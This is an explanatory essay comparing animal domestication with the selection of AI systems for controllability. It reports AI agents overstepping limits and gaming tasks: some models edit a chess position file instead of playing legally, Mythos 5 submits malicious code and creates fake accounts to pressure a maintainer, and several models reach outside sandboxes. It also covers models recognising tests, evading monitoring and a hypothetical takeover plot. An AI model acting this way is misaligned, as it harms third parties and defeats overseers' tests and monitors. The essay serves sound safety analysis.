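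Prehistoric extinctions are a harsher example of what a large difference in intelligence can do. Boudry argues that predators rarely kill all their prey, but he makes an exception for humans, whose ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AI would be in a weaker position than those humans because it would have to compete with well-behaved AI systems on our side. This hope is reasonable if those systems are about as capable as the feral ones and as well behaved as they seem, but people would have chosen them with the same imperfect tests.

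### Breeding for tameness and breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think domestication gives false reassurance about AI. According to Boudry, they argue that breeders selected livestock and crops for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect whether people can control them, but that AI developers will probably select for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control".

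The claim about livestock is not true of domestication in general. Belyaev and Trut deliberately selected their foxes only for tameness, which is a form of controllability. Dog breeders have also selected against aggression and for readiness to follow commands. People can therefore select successfully for controllability, at least in animals less intelligent than themselves.

The claim about AI is harder to assess, because nobody has bred an animal for general intelligence over many generations to see whether it stayed tame. The closest evidence concerns the reverse, whether selecting for tameness affects intelligence. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes Duke University anthropologist Brian Hare's question of whether breeders selected dogs for their skill at reading people, or whether this skill was a by-product of selection against fear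 and aggression.

In 2005, Hare and colleagues found that pups from Belyaev's tame line followed a person's pointing as well as dog puppies did, and better than foxes from an unselected line. Nobody had bred the tame foxes for this skill. A genetic correlation works in both directions, so breeding foxes to follow gestures might also make them tamer, which is the opposite of what Müller and colleagues fear. But following a pointing finger is a narrow skill that may come easily to any fox calm enough to pay attention to a person, so the result is weak evidence about the ability to plan or write software.

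AI developers, too, select for more than ability. Boudry points out that customers, companies and regulators want obedient, helpful AI systems, and that developers respond to bad behaviour by retraining their models. But a system can become both more capable and more obedient and still be less safe. If it becomes able to do ten times as much damage and misbehaves half as often, the expected damage is five times as great.

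In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues also mention a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. For example, a guide dog that always obeyed would be easier to control but less useful near traffic, and a mistaken refusal does little harm. An AI agent that can run a company's computers without asking for permission is more useful than one that must ask at every step, but its mistakes can do much more harm.

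### Boudry's example of chess computers

Boudry replies that greater intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and the best programs now easily beat every human grandmaster, but they are no harder to switch off than before. Boudry thinks an urge to preserve oneself or to dominate has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

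Chess computers are a good counterexample to the idea that any increase in intelligence makes a system harder to control, but a chess program only chooses moves on a board. Its score depends on the position of the pieces, and neither its operator nor the power switch is part of the game. Even a perfect chess program has no move that would stop someone from unplugging the computer.

An agent with access to a whole computer has more ways to win at chess than a chess program does. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked language models to win against a strong chess program and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some changed the file that recorded the position instead of winning by legal moves.

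Boudry also distinguishes two meanings of "goal". An evolved animal has lasting drives in every situation, including a drive to survive, whereas a program has a narrow target that somebody gave it. A language model does nothing until somebody runs it, so it cannot plot while idle. However, a narrow target can be enough to cause harm once the system is running.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst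 run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm. The exercise had already given the model a goal to pursue, so it did not need an evolved drive for power to act this way.

### Why recognising a test weakens selection

People select animals and AI systems by their observed behaviour. This works only if behaviour in the test resembles behaviour elsewhere. Belyaev's fox pups could not have faked tameness to get into the breeding programme, because they did not know that the monthly stroking would decide which of them had young.

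Some animals notice when people are watching. In 2003, Josep Call and colleagues forbade dogs to take a piece of food. The dogs took it more often when the person left the room, turned away or closed their eyes than when the person watched them. An owner can still use a hidden camera to see what such a dog does alone, since a dog does not know what a camera is for. A language model, however, may have read about cameras, AI companies and safety tests. UK AISI describes an agent that used its situation and its knowledge of the institute's work to infer that it was inside an isolated test environment.

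A little algebra shows how this can mislead a developer. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability u when it thinks a task is real and with probability v when it thinks the task is a test. If it takes a fraction a of tests for tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

T = av + (1 − a)u

If it also mistakes a fraction b of real tasks for tests, its rate in actual use is

D = bv + (1 − b)u

Suppose a developer is choosing between two models. Model A misbehaves in 5 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of real tasks, however it classifies them. Model B misbehaves in 20 per cent of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If model B classifies 90 per cent of tests correctly and mistakes 10 per cent of real tasks for tests, it misbehaves in 2 per cent of tests and 18 per cent of real tasks. A developer who relied on the tests would choose model B, even though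 it misbehaves more often than model A in real tasks.

If a model behaves better in tests it recognises than in tests it doesn't, it can improve its test result by recognising more tests, without behaving any better in real use. Repeatedly selecting models on that result can then favour test recognition, much as trapping can favour animals that avoid traps. This can happen without any model planning it, as long as the developer keeps choosing the models with the best results.

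The effect can also go the other way. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people, in which case v is higher than u and the test overstates the danger. Whether the test overstates or understates the danger depends on how the model's beliefs change its behaviour, which a single test result does not show.

### Results for Claude models in late 2026

Anthropic's own tests show a large improvement since Mythos 5. In November 2026, the company reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also notes that the tests were controlled.

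This is good evidence that the newer model behaves better in tests of this kind, but it does not show how often the model breaks rules in ordinary work, where most tasks offer less temptation. It also measures only one kind of misconduct. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives a model a routine task and leaves something useful just outside a faulty sandbox. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they misbehaved there far less often than earlier models.

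O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried three precautions: telling the model what the sandbox is and what rules apply, checking its actions before they run, and giving it a way to report faults in the sandbox. With simple measures of this kind, models reached outside the sandbox up to 96 per cent less often. These measures change the conditions the model works in rather than the model itself, so they are more like a fence and a warning sign than like better breeding.

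Another figure of 96 per cent makes the test results harder to interpret. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This does not show that the model behaved well because of that suspicion, or that it could tell tests from real work. The suspicion would not help to distinguish the two if it also occurred in 96 per cent of real tasks, but it would be a useful clue if it occurred in only 5 per cent of them, because it would then be about 19 times as common in tests.

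Another set of figures comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits of its own models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had influenced the model's behaviour. The score indicated an influence on a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

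Developers can suppress the internal activity that represents being in a test and see whether the model acts differently. When Anthropic did this in 2025 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Breeders have no equivalent method, because they cannot remove a dog's belief that its owner is watching while the owner is still in the room.

Mythos 5's behaviour in the July incident shows that suspecting a test is different from recognising one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore recommend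 that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

Testers can also cause this mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, which suggests such incidents are rare.

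Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 when AISI replayed the July scenario, but their outputs also described the scenario as a test more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement. Both explanations could be partly right, because training can change both how a model behaves and how readily it classifies a situation as a test.

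Besides testing an AI system, developers can monitor it while it works, often by having another AI system check its actions and the reasoning it writes down. This is a little like a mahout watching an elephant for signs of musth, a job that would be much harder if bulls could learn to hide them. UK AISI finds that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is better at avoiding monitoring.

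### Treating AI as people treat domesticated animals

The philosopher Luise Müller uses domestication to answer a different question from the one in *Evolvable AI*: how can people live safely with agents that are capable but have no moral agency? A moral agent, in this sense, can ask whether a rule is justified and help change it. A dog can learn not to bite the postman without understanding why biting is wrong.

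Müller mainly criticizes the project of building moral machines. In Müller's view, engineers cannot give AI the full moral agency of a human, because AI cannot step back from its rules and judge them. They could build a machine that applies moral rules correctly, which would be useful, but it could not help decide what the rules should be. Müller therefore proposes that people accept the difference between AI and humans, as they did with animals, and train AI to follow rules that people write.

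On this view, people also remain responsible for what AI does. Medieval courts sometimes put pigs on trial for killing people, but modern law holds the owner responsible. Müller wants every autonomous AI system to have a human who is liable for it. If that made some systems too expensive to operate, people would stop using them, much as they keep dangerous animals out of human society when owners cannot make them safe.

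The rules would vary with the system and its use. People should be more cautious when a system acts more independently or when its users depend on it heavily, for example when people with dementia have a care robot. The comparison with animals does not extend to welfare. Müller thinks we owe animals moral consideration because they can suffer, but owe AI none because it has no experiences or interests of its own.

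Müller was writing about systems such as GPT-3, and today's models can criticise their rules and propose better ones. This weakens the claim that AI cannot reflect on rules, though a model may produce a good criticism without being motivated by it. The proposal about responsibility does not depend on that claim, since a company can be liable for a system however it works internally.

Liability depends on the owner being able to do something about the danger. A dog owner who fears a lawsuit can buy a muzzle. The owner of an AI system that no available restraint could contain could avoid liability only by not running it. That might be the right result, but only if the owner recognised the danger in time. Müller's proposal is therefore a good account of who should answer for AI, but it does not explain how they would keep control of it.

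### Imagining pets as intelligent as people

Several writers have tried to separate intelligence from character by imagining a more intelligent pet. In *From HAL to Pal*, the technologist Watson asks whether a gentle golden retriever would be dangerous if it suddenly reached human intelligence. Watson thinks it might cause harm by accident but would mostly mean well. *Making Dogs Smarter Than Humans*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, turns to dogs after finding fault with the alternatives. The essay argues that nobody could be certain an AI would stay friendly, and that a person with superhuman intelligence might have "a screw loose somewhere".

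However, a dog's affection might not be enough to keep it under human control if it were more intelligent. A dog that hates being left alone waits by the door or chews a shoe. With human intelligence, it could hide the car keys, or call its owner's employer and resign on the owner's behalf. It would have the same affection and the same drive, but far more ways to act on that drive. One contributor to a forum debate about AI imagines superintelligent dogs that replace people with owners who love and care for them more deeply than people could.

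Participants in a related forum debate discussed cats because they are less sociable than dogs and their ancestors did not have to hunt or herd alongside people. One participant found it encouraging that cats still mostly do not scheme against their owners. But this may be because cats cannot plan well enough. If so, their behavior does not show what a more intelligent cat would do, and one intelligent enough to provide for itself might leave.

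In these examples, the animal becomes more intelligent all at once. A breeder would have to increase its intelligence gradually, and could select for good behaviour at every step. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably work at least across the present range of human ability. He thinks it might keep working far beyond that range if the cleverest of the friendly humans continued to run the programme carefully.

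Critics answer that selection improves only what the breeder checks. Breeders who wanted pugs with flat faces also got pugs that struggle to breathe. Dogs vary within limits that people know well, because they share most of their biology with other mammals, but AI systems could differ from one another in ways nobody has thought to examine. Christiano's argument therefore works best if breeders can still discover their mistakes in animals as clever as themselves.

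The debate that brought in cats had started with octopuses, as an example of a mind very unlike ours. In the imagined scenario, a company breeds octopuses until they are as capable as the best AI researchers, selecting for kindness, loyalty and obedience and correcting every problem its tests reveal. It ends up with five million of them working together and using their own language, which no human understands. The author at first put the chance that the octopuses would be secretly plotting to take power at about 65 per cent, and guessed that a colleague would say about 90.

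Another participant thought this was much too high. Dogs are friendly and foxes became tame within a few generations, so friendliness seems easier to breed than the ability to do research, and the octopuses would probably become friendly first. People could also learn the private language by asking some octopuses to translate messages and checking the answers against messages people already understood. The octopuses could defeat this check only if nearly all of them coordinated their lies.

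The author later lowered the estimate to about 50 per cent, after giving more weight to the fact that the octopuses had shown no sign of plotting even when they had become very clever. The estimate fell to about 20 per cent if the octopuses had no private language. These numbers are guesses about an imaginary animal, but they depended heavily on whether people could understand what the octopuses told one another.
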